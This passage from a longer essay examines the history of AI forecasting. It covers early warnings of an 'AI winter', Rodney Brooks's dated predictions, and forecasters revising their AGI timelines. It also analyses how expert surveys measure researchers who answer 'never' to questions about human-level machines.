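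In 1984 some senior researchers held a panel discussion on the dangers of this success. The moderator, Drew McDermott, described a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He urged them to prevent an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". AI researchers introduced the phrase, now a favourite of the field's critics, near the height of the boom.

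Minsky shared some of these doubts, despite his earlier forecasts. That year, *Fortune* magazine reported that he and Roger Schank thought expert systems mainly used twenty-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. They believed real advances would require new ideas.

The panel's fears came true. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and many companies that sold expert systems failed or moved into other work. But McDermott's warning was about customers' and investors' expectations for the next few years. People who cite the AI winters as evidence that human-level machines are impossible or centuries away are treating a correct forecast about the near-term market as a forecast about what machines can eventually do.

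### Brooks and his dates

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, was confident that AGI was far off. Brooks (2017) wrote that AGI is "of course" possible in principle, and that he would never have gone into the field otherwise. But he thought people might not be clever enough to work out how to build it, and that even if they were, it was "far, far further away" than many pundits claimed.

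His main evidence was slow progress. He wrote that AGI research was stuck on problems of reasoning and common sense that were at least fifty years old. Simulating a brain looked no easier. Biologists had known for about thirty years how the 302 neurons of a tiny worm connect, yet a project to simulate the worm was by its own account less than half finished.

Brooks sometimes came close to suspending judgement. When people told him he didn't appreciate how powerful AGI would be, he replied that nobody could know the properties of something nobody knew how to build. This is a good objection to confident stories about what such machines will do. But he added that "we have no idea whether it can even exist", which is hard to reconcile with "of course". Not knowing how to build AGI also makes it harder to know how far away it is.

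He also wrote in 2017 that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. He took this as a sign that AI was a long way from being better than people at writing AI systems. His description was accurate, but AI had less far to go than it suggested. Williams notes that in 2026 AI systems have found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used software, which is well beyond any beginner.

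On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of predictions with dates, which few critics have done. He promised to score them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. Many of the predictions give a year before which he was confident something would not happen.

| Prediction made in January 2018 | Brooks's date |
|---|---|
| The field agrees on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 |
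| An AI system has a continuing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 |
| Driverless taxis in part of a major US city take passengers between any two points | No earlier than 2032 |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 |
| A robot understands its own existence, or people's, as well as a six-year-old understands people | Not in his lifetime |

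Brooks counted the first prediction as a success after ChatGPT appeared. This was generous, since language models are themselves a product of deep learning. In his review of January 2023 he concluded that progress would be even slower overall than he had thought five years earlier. But the taxi prediction has gone badly. Waymo's driverless cars were taking passengers wherever they liked within parts of Phoenix and San Francisco years before 2032. Brooks has stressed that human staff help such cars remotely when they get stuck, and whether the prediction has already failed depends on how much that help matters. People can at least argue about whether it has failed because it has a date, which Shannon's "long way" lacks.

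### How confident doubts have fared

For most of AI's history, people who doubted the optimists' dates were right. Someone who predicted every ten years from 1961 that there would be no human-level machine within the next ten would have been right six times by 2021. But making that prediction takes no knowledge of AI, and its past success doesn't show when it will first be wrong. Forecasts of particular achievements a few years ahead are a better test of a forecaster's knowledge.

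The Forecasting Research Institute collected many such forecasts in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI and in other catastrophic risks. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams, where they tried to persuade one another. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and the institute offered rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

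One question was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching that standard by 2025, and the AI experts gave it 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system reached it, scoring 35 points out of 42, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

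Both groups had thought this very unlikely, but the experts had given it almost four times the superforecasters' probability. On this evidence alone, someone who had considered the two groups equally trustworthy on AI should now favour the experts by nearly four to one. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, even after months of discussion with each other. On four questions about that progress, including this one, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and the experts 24.6%.

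Confident doubts have done better against the boldest optimistic predictions. AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 five of them had come due, and only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including forecasts that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their loudness are a poor sample, but they suggest that doubting a company leader's deadline for next year is much safer than being nearly certain that something won't happen within three years.

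### People who changed their minds

Several forecasters have admitted to underestimating AI progress. In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing the AI companies' hype. He also estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. In October 2026 he found those estimates too low.

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, had a narrower doubt. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he suspected that they might be the wrong tool for the job. A year later de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that AI forecasters held five of the top ten places in a major competition. He thinks his description was probably true when he wrote it, and it is only the suspicion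 about the tool that he has dropped. (He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has an interest in their success, but the competition's rankings are public.)

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he has spent a year and a half arguing that AI models lack basic abilities to learn, and that this makes them less productive. He still thinks so, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI will speed up the research that produces better AI.

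By November such reversals were common enough to make the news. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. Experts who say it may arrive that soon can still think it will probably take longer.

Many people revised their dates after METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the revisions were in the right direction but badly overdue, and asks what else people had expected METR to find, given what the companies had already said about their own pace. He also worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027 is as bad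 as one that assumes it won't.

Ten months earlier, forecasts had been moving the other way. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* quoted Malcolm Murray, an expert on AI risk, as saying in January 2026 that many people had moved their dates later over the past year as they noticed how uneven AI's abilities were. Both revisions may have been sensible responses to new evidence. But if a few months of news can move so many forecasts by years, first one way and then the other, the evidence does not support great confidence in a late date or an early one, and in that respect Pierce's answer has held up well.

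### Doubts about speed

Today's best-informed sceptics mostly accept that AI will keep improving, but dispute how fast, or how soon the improvement will change people's lives. Williams separates three predictions that are often made together: that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI; that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person at virtually every mental task; and that those systems will then transform the world almost at once, perhaps fitting a century of technological progress into a decade. Each prediction covers both the direction of change and its speed, and Williams's responsible sceptic doubts the speed.

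He concedes that none of the sceptics' arguments he knows of is decisive, so sceptics have to allow that their opponents may be right. He thinks governments and others should give that possibility serious weight. He also says that the best of these arguments show, at most, that progress will be slower, more uneven and less dramatic than enthusiasts expect, not that it will lead to a different outcome. And he admits that enthusiasts seem to have predicted what AI can do better than many of their critics have.

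In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure the difference between forecasts and reality. He compared estimates of the longest tasks AI can manage, based on METR's test results, with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimated length was 33 times what OpenAI's records showed and 41 times what Google's showed.

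Even a difference this large would not delay anything for long if it stayed the same. Thirty-three is about five doublings, so at METR's recent rate of one doubling every three or four months, AI would reach any given level in real work about 15 to 20 months after reaching it in the tests. Naam's better argument is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, the tasks in OpenAI's records lengthened much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, forecasts based on the tests will be increasingly wrong, although four months is a short period on which to base that conclusion. Naam, too, calls AI's real abilities impressive.

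### Doubts about effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's abilities to go on improving quickly, but they argue that society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but a new drug also has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They therefore doubt that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, as many enthusiasts expect.

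Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by whether people take AI's power to transform society seriously and whether they take the obstacles seriously. Many heads of AI companies take the power seriously but not the obstacles. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow AI down because they also expect it to overcome every obstacle. Other people see the obstacles clearly but treat them as a reason to keep everything as it is. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously and want to reform institutions so that the benefits arrive sooner. In medicine, for example, they ask how drug testing could become faster.

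Narayanan and Kapoor had laid the foundations for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to contrast their view with the idea of AI as a separate and possibly superintelligent species. The word does not mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

In 2026, Kapoor and colleagues made substantial concessions, calling AI transformative and taking seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and long, messy tasks without such answers. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits this pattern, since a computer can check a proof. They plan to repeat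 the test regularly with better models, so future results could refute this part of their case. Their claim about society doesn't depend on the test, because hospitals and courts might still take decades to change even if human-level machines arrived next year.

An enthusiast can answer that sufficiently capable machines would get round the obstacles, for instance by simulating trials well enough to replace most of them. Regulators would still have to accept the simulations, and the public may be slow to trust a technology even when the evidence for it is good. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

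### Who has to prove what

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which expectation counts as cautious. Williams starts from the principle that "crazy things rarely happen", and thinks enthusiasts need extraordinary evidence because they are predicting the largest and fastest transformation in history. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a forum post that people were debating in May 2026, argues instead that AI has been improving along a steady trend. New technical obstacles or political intervention could break the trend, but the post calls expecting a break "hardly a conservative position". On this view, late dates remain possible, but sceptics can no longer dismiss early ones as speculation.

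The sceptic Yarrow Bouchard replied that the growth in AI companies' revenue might reflect an investment bubble, or products that are useful for narrow purposes but will not lead to AGI soon. Bouchard added that only a small minority of professional investors believe AGI is near.

Optimists and critics are each right about a different prediction. It is now cautious to expect that AI will be noticeably better in a year, and anyone who denies this should explain what will stop the trend. The claim that AI will transform the economy within a few years is still extraordinary, because no earlier technology has done so that quickly. The prediction of human-level machines falls somewhere between the two, and critics who are sure that such machines are many decades away now need arguments as detailed as those they demand from optimists.

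## How many researchers answer "never" in surveys

Surveys are a better guide than famous critics to how many AI researchers think machines will never match people, because people rarely become famous for moderate opinions. But the share of respondents who answer "never" has ranged from about 1% to 41%, and much of the difference seems to come from the questions. Few respondents ruled it out when asked about machines doing people's work. The 41% came from a question about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, which some people may have taken to include consciousness.

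| Respondents | Replies (response rate) | Milestone | Could they answer "never"? | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists, 1972 | 67 (unknown) | Computers with adult human intelligence | Apparently not | Unknown |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 (unknown) | Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | Yes | 41% |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 (about 41%) | Replacing people in virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes | 6% |
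| Four groups of experts, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Doing most professions as well as a typical person | Yes, for each of three probabilities | 1.2%, 4.1% and 16.5% |
| Fellows of an AI society, 2016 | 80 (41%) | Superintelligence | Yes | 25% |
| Authors of AI papers, 2022 | 738 (17%) | Doing every task better and more cheaply than people | Only by writing it in | Not published |
| Authors of AI papers, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | The same as in 2022 | Only by writing it in | Not published |
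| Forecasting panel, 2026 | At least 264 (unknown) | Most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists | No | None |

### The poll of 1972

The oldest known survey on the subject dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who defended AI against Lighthill on television the following year, published the results. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would have the intelligence of an adult human. It is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself, according to *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI.

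Muehlhauser reports that 27% of the respondents expected success within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. (These add up to 101% because of rounding.) *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the same results as percentages that add up to only 62, so its figures are probably numbers of respondents.

The 42% is not a "never" share. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) notes that the survey seems to have offered only five answers, the last of which was "more than 50 years". A computer scientist who thought success impossible could only choose that answer or leave the question blank. Grace counts 63 answers, so four of the 67 people apparently left it blank. The share who would have answered "never" is therefore between zero and about 45%.

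The "never" share was probably not near the top of that range. The same poll had a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. People who saw a substantial risk almost certainly thought such machines were possible. The "never" share could therefore have reached 45% only if nearly everyone who called the risk negligible did so because they expected no such machines, rather than harmless ones.

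The poll also shows that not everyone in early AI expected quick success. The median answer was 50 years, longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. The poll collected 63 answers, and Grace points out that a well-known database of AI predictions contains only 11 others from before 1980.

### The 41% at Dartmouth

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50 to mark 50 years since the original workshop. Participants answered a multiple-choice question about when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". The organisers did not publish these results but later gave them to Müller and Bostrom.

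The voters included many prominent researchers, but AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* repeats Muehlhauser's warning that many were probably students. The American military's research agency had paid for several dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to attend. The results don't show how each group voted.

Like the students, some of the speakers had doubts. Five men who had taken part in the 1956 workshop spoke at the conference, and they disagreed about the next 50 years. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056, but not certain. Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. Trenchard More thought machines were very unlikely ever to match the human imagination, which is close to saying this is impossible.

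The question's wording is a bigger problem than who voted. It echoes the conjecture in the 1955 Dartmouth proposal by asking about every feature of intelligence. This standard is very demanding, because a machine that could do everything except appreciate a joke would fail it. Muehlhauser also suggests that some people took the question to be partly about consciousness. Someone who answered "never" for that reason was making a claim about understanding, and might still have expected machines to do any job a person can do.

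Two other votes on the same day support this explanation. One was about when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a "machine simulation of human thought", and 19 of 89 voters (21%) answered "never". The other was about understanding the brain's architecture well enough for the same purpose, and 15 of 110 (14%) answered "never". Changing the question cut the share of "never" answers by about two-thirds among mostly the same people.

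Some people must have given both kinds of answer. If all 110 people who voted on the brain's architecture also voted on simulating every aspect of intelligence, then of the 50 who answered "never" about simulation, at most 13 skipped the architecture question and at most 15 answered "never" to it. That leaves at least 22 who thought that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, but that people would one day know enough to build a simulation of human thought. These answers are consistent if "every aspect" included something beyond thought, or if the voters expected people to have the knowledge without ever using it.

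### What a "never" box measures

Five years later, participants at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford filled in a more careful questionnaire. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including ones requiring common sense, social skills or scientific creativity. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming that no global catastrophe stopped progress. They could write "never" if they thought it would never happen.

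Two of the 35 respondents implied that success was impossible. Three others gave a year for a 50% chance of success but answered "never" for a 90% chance, which implies that they put the chance of eventual success between 50% and 90%. These three expected human-level machines, so counting them among those who thought AI impossible would be a mistake.

Readers can easily make the same mistake with Müller and Bostrom's better-known survey from 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people and received 170 replies. Their milestone was a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". For each of the three probabilities, respondents chose a year up to 5000 or ticked a box marked "never".

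| Probability | People who ticked "never" | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 (1.2%) | The chance that it ever happens is below 10% |
| 50% | 7 (4.1%) | The chance that it ever happens is below 50% |
| 90% | 28 (16.5%) | The chance that it ever happens is below 90% |

Only two people came close to claiming that AI is impossible. The 16.5% includes at least 21 people who did not tick "never" for a 50% chance, so it overstates the share of experts who think AI is impossible. Most of these people presumably thought success more likely than not.

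Müller and Bostrom left out the "never" answers when they calculated their median dates. This hardly affects the median for a 50% chance, 2040, because only seven people ticked "never". But the median for a 90% chance, 2075, is misleading. If everyone answered, it is the middle date among the 142 people who named one. Counting the other 28 as later than any date would move the median to about the 85th of those 142 dates, and so to a later year.

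The share of "never" answers depends heavily on which question is counted. On the same form, respondents could tick any number of research approaches that might contribute most to creating such machines, and 17.8% of them, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven ticked "never" for a 50% chance. The others among the 30 either named a year by which they thought success at least as likely as not, or skipped that question. Perhaps some of the 30 meant that no single method would be enough. Critics and optimists could therefore quote very different figures, 17.8% and 1.2% respectively, from the same group of respondents.

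The sample probably had too few strong doubters. Of the 170 replies, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a group committed to that goal. Hubert Dreyfus answered his invitation with "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not answered and got three more replies, none of which suggested that most invitees, who had not replied, expected later dates. They acknowledge that three replies are too few to settle the matter.

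The same weakness is worse in an earlier poll. It covered only 21 people, all at a 2009 conference on AGI, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes them as probably highly selected for optimism. Still, the 29 replies Müller and Bostrom received from the 100 most-cited authors in AI were not much more cautious than the others, with a median year of 2050 for a 50% chance.

### A quarter of the fellows

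The share answering "never" was much higher in a 2016 poll of distinguished researchers. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they thought people would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never".

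Etzioni used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. A fellow who expected machines to equal people in all their work could therefore still answer "never". Respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey treated equalling people and far surpassing them as separate steps. They estimated the chance that machines able to carry out most professions would lead within 30 years to machines that greatly surpassed everyone in most professions. The median estimate was 50% among the most-cited authors and 90% among those who had attended AGI conferences.

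Etzioni's fellows also had to choose a single answer, so a fellow who gave superintelligence a 30% chance of ever existing might reasonably have chosen "never" as the most likely outcome. The nearest equivalent in Müller and Bostrom's survey is therefore the 4.1% who said the chance would never reach 50%, rather than the 1.2% who said it would never reach 10%. Twenty of the 80 fellows answered "never", but the poll doesn't show how many of them thought superintelligence impossible.

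### "Never" as 100 million years

AI Impacts ran the largest of these surveys, writing to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2022 and 2023. The surveys defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked respondents to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would use them, and to assume that science continued without major disruption.

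The form had no "never" box. A random half of the respondents gave the number of years until they thought the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and some wrote "never" or "infinity". In the 2022 survey, Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with the latest year anyone else had given, and in 2023 they replaced them with 100 million years. They did not report how many people had written "never", but they published the anonymised answers, so other researchers could count how many had.

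Even a complete count of "never" answers would leave out half the sample, who instead gave the chance of success within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone who thinks success is impossible would answer 0% each time, but so would someone who is certain that it will happen in 2100.

Grace and colleagues also combined the answers in a way that makes doubt hard to see. They fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of curve, to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. Every gamma distribution eventually rises to 100%, so if someone thinks there is a 30% chance that machines will never reach the milestone, the method can only represent that person as expecting a very long wait.

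This makes little difference to forecasts for the next few decades. A respondent who wrote "never" for all three probabilities gets a curve that stays close to zero for millions of years, and so adds almost nothing to the average in 2047, the year it reached 50% in the 2023 survey. A forecast should treat someone who expects the machines never to arrive this way. Grace and colleagues' estimate of 2047 therefore includes the people who answered "never", unlike Müller and Bostrom's estimate of 2040.

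Only about one in six invited people took part, so the sample could still contain too few doubters. The organisers tried to prevent this by paying respondents $50 and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They found no sign of a large bias. Most respondents had no special interest in the subject, and only 7.6% had thought a great deal about when such machines might arrive.

But a small bias would matter more for a "never" share than for a median date. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that around 10% of the people who didn't take part might have stayed away because of their opinions. Grace thinks this is unlikely and would have little effect on the main results anyway. But 85% of the people invited in 2023 didn't take part, and 10% of those is 8.5% of everyone invited. If most of them stayed away because they thought the subject was nonsense,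 the true "never" share could be more than double a figure of 4% or 5%.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon".

### Tasks, jobs and years

The AI Impacts surveys provide the best evidence of how much wording matters, because the organisers randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question. Some forecast when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which the organisers called the full automation of labour.

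| Year of survey | Even chance of doing every task | Even chance of doing every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

These gaps are hard to justify. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people should also be able to do every occupation better, or very nearly. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. The order of the questions may be one. Before estimating a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most popular suggestions were jobs in computing and mathematics, which are close to the respondents' own. People who have just thought about the hardest case may well give a later date than people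 who picture "every task" in the abstract.

A smaller change to the question also had a large effect. In 2023, some respondents were asked when the chance of machines doing every task would reach given levels, and others were asked how likely it was by given years. On average, the first group put an even chance 17 years away, in about 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

If such changes can move a date by 17 or 70 years, the share of "never" answers to a single question deserves little trust, especially when the milestone is as vague as simulating every aspect of intelligence. The surveys also set very different standards for the machines. The survey at the 2011 Oxford conference covered only cognitive tasks. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most professions, though not necessarily all, as well as a typical person. Grace and colleagues asked about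 machines that could beat human workers at every task, including physical work, and at a lower price. Someone who doubts that robots will ever be cheaper than cleaners could truthfully answer "never" to Grace and colleagues and "2040" to the other two surveys.

### Dates that assume success

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If they did agree, the median expert expected it to happen in 2050. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, but expected 2047.

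Grace and colleagues also reported 2047, but as the year by which the average respondent thought success as likely as not, allowing for those who thought it would never happen. The superforecasters' date assumes success this century. Without that assumption, their chance of success by 2047 is roughly 80% × 50%, or 40%. Quoting both dates as evidence that the two groups agreed would hide this difference, and the groups also used different definitions.

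The remaining 20% covers more than the chance that AGI will never arrive. It also includes the chance that AGI will arrive after 2100, and the chance that somebody will build such a system but most of the panel won't agree it counts, perhaps because running it costs more than five times as much as employing people, the limit in the institute's definition. The median expert may therefore put the chance that AGI will never arrive well below 20%.

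Panels with the same average estimate can also differ in how many members think success is impossible. If every member gives an 80% chance, nobody would answer "never". If a fifth are sure it is impossible and the rest are sure it will happen, the average is still 80%, but one in five would answer "never". The median in that case would be 100%, so the reported median of 80% shows that this panel was not divided so extremely. A few members may still have given no chance at all.

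### Doubting the method

In March 2025, AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. People often quote this figure to show that experts reject AGI, but it only measures opinion on whether a particular method will work. Marcus, LeCun and Chollet could all have given that answer without doubting that AGI will come.

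The 76% is therefore compatible with the Forecasting Research Institute's 80%. A researcher can think that making today's systems larger won't be enough and also that somebody will find what is missing before 2100. Many of Müller and Bostrom's respondents seem to have thought something similar. When asked which approaches might contribute most, 32.5% included methods that were "currently completely unknown", yet only 4.1% of the sample chose "never" when asked when the chance of success would reach 50%.

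The AAAI respondents also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach, so some who answered "very unlikely" may have been thinking only of larger language models trained on more text.

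## Whose opinion represents the experts

Surveys count whoever replies, but a claim about what critics of AI "typically" say can rest on other counts. "Typically" could refer to most of the people who criticise AI in public, most of the criticism they publish, the critics journalists quote most often, or most of the doubters in the field, many of whom never write about the subject. These counts can give different answers. Suppose 100 researchers in a field have doubts about human-level machines and 20 of them say so publicly.

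| Main claim | Doubters in the field | Public critics | Works they publish | Quotations in newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can never do it | 4 | 2 | 45 | 50 |
| Present methods will fail | 25 | 11 | 22 | 60 |
| Success is far off | 65 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Machines would not really understand | 6 | 3 | 5 | 180 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 | 300 |

Most of the 100 doubters think success is far off, and only four think AI is impossible. Most of the public critics object to a particular method. But two authors who think AI is impossible wrote most of the published criticism, and journalists mostly quote a philosopher with a memorable story about a machine that understands nothing. Someone who learned about this field in a library would conclude that its critics think AI is impossible.

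Searle's Chinese room argument is far better known than Pierce's refusal to predict, but that doesn't show how many researchers agreed with either man.

Politicians also have to decide who speaks for the experts. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction, signed by Geoffrey Hinton and many other researchers. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited it as a warning from "scientists and experts". Fisher and Severini object that he presented the signatories' opinion as that of experts in general, who were deeply divided.

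### A database of published predictions

Even a large collection of predictions may not avoid the bias towards famous critics. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with advanced AI, searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found the 257 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala used in 2012. Only 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

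To compare these 95 forecasts, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the median expert's date if a forecast combined several opinions. He did not adjust the dates of forecasts about machines slightly below or far above the human level. He also had to interpret phrases such as "during this century". These rules are reasonable, but they can turn an admission of ignorance into a forecast. McCarthy's "five to 500 years", for example, would become the year 2229.

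Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the dated forecasts as expert, meaning they came from people with a background in AI, software or a related field. The other 33 came from journalists, writers and amateurs. Of the expert forecasts, 21 were for AI in 16 to 25 years, as were 13 of the non-expert ones. The rest of the two groups' forecasts were spread out in almost the same way, as were 15 forecasts that had already failed.

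Their explanation was that people who predict AI get almost none of the practice that produces good judgement. A weather forecaster makes a similar prediction every day and soon finds out whether it was right. Someone who predicts human-level machines is predicting something that has never existed, and may not live to see the result. Experts and non-experts may therefore be guessing in the same way.

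Grace later reported that the comparison's result came from a spreadsheet error, so it is poor evidence that experts know no more than other people. The argument about practice doesn't depend on the comparison, and neither does the fact that forecasters' dates were often fifty years apart. When two dates are that far apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more.

The choice of forecasters is a more serious weakness. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a collection that grew out of the same search, and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists about the future of humanity. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. His interviewees were a varied group, including the mathematician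 Timothy Gowers and the historian Richard Carrier, but they all answered much the same questions at about the same time.

The searchers probably found these people because they were easy to find. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders was active on the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser suggests that searchers with friends in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts. He found several forecasts that were missing from the collection.

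Even a perfect search would have missed most doubters, because critics who think AI is impossible have no date to give and those who suspend judgement may not make a prediction at all. In the invented field, at most four of the 100 doubters would have published a date. If the field also had 20 optimists and ten of them published dates, a researcher would find at most 14 dated forecasts, ten of them optimistic, even though doubters outnumbered optimists five to one.

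The database can't show what share of critics think AI is impossible. The 162 predictions without dates include some impossibility claims, but also scenarios, plans and remarks about particular obstacles.

### Etzioni against Bostrom

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni published his poll of AAAI fellows in *MIT Technology Review*, under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He was arguing against Nick Bostrom, who had warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines far cleverer than people might destroy humanity. Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main evidence about when such machines might arrive came from surveys of researchers' opinions. The subtitle of Etzioni's article described the fellows in his own survey as "the people who should really know".

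AAAI chooses its fellows for important contributions to AI, usually made over at least ten years. But according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, Etzioni polled them on only one question, when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". He treated any date more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Since 67.5% of the fellows chose such a date and 25% answered "never", he could present more than nine in ten of them as unworried.

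Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked about threats, whereas Müller and Bostrom had. More than half of the most-cited researchers who answered that earlier survey gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would be bad for humanity overall, or catastrophic. Only 29 of the most-cited researchers had answered, so "more than half" may mean as few as 15 people.

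Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about dates. More than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach an even chance of human-level machines. Superintelligence is harder to achieve, so most of the fellows Etzioni surveyed could be expected to choose "more than 25 years" too.

Russell had given that answer in the poll himself, so Etzioni's interpretation counted one of the best-known people worried about superintelligence among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom also thought the survey dates gave too little weight to a late arrival. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) confirms that its author and Bostrom both expected human-level machines later than AI scientists tend to. People can think a danger is decades away and still want to prepare for it, as many do with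 climate change.

Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. They were mocking his method, and their version has a similar fault, since some of the 75% may have thought success only likely.

Etzioni apologised in November for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still considered his data useful, and said he and his critics agreed that claims about AI's risks should rest on data.

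The choice between distinguished fellows and highly cited authors may matter less than either side supposed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports another survey from 2016, found that researchers' seniority and citation counts did not predict the dates they gave for human-level machines. But researchers from Asia expected such machines in 30 years, on average, while those from North America expected them in 74. A poll of an American society's fellows might therefore give later dates than a poll of equally distinguished researchers in China.

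### "Probably even possible"

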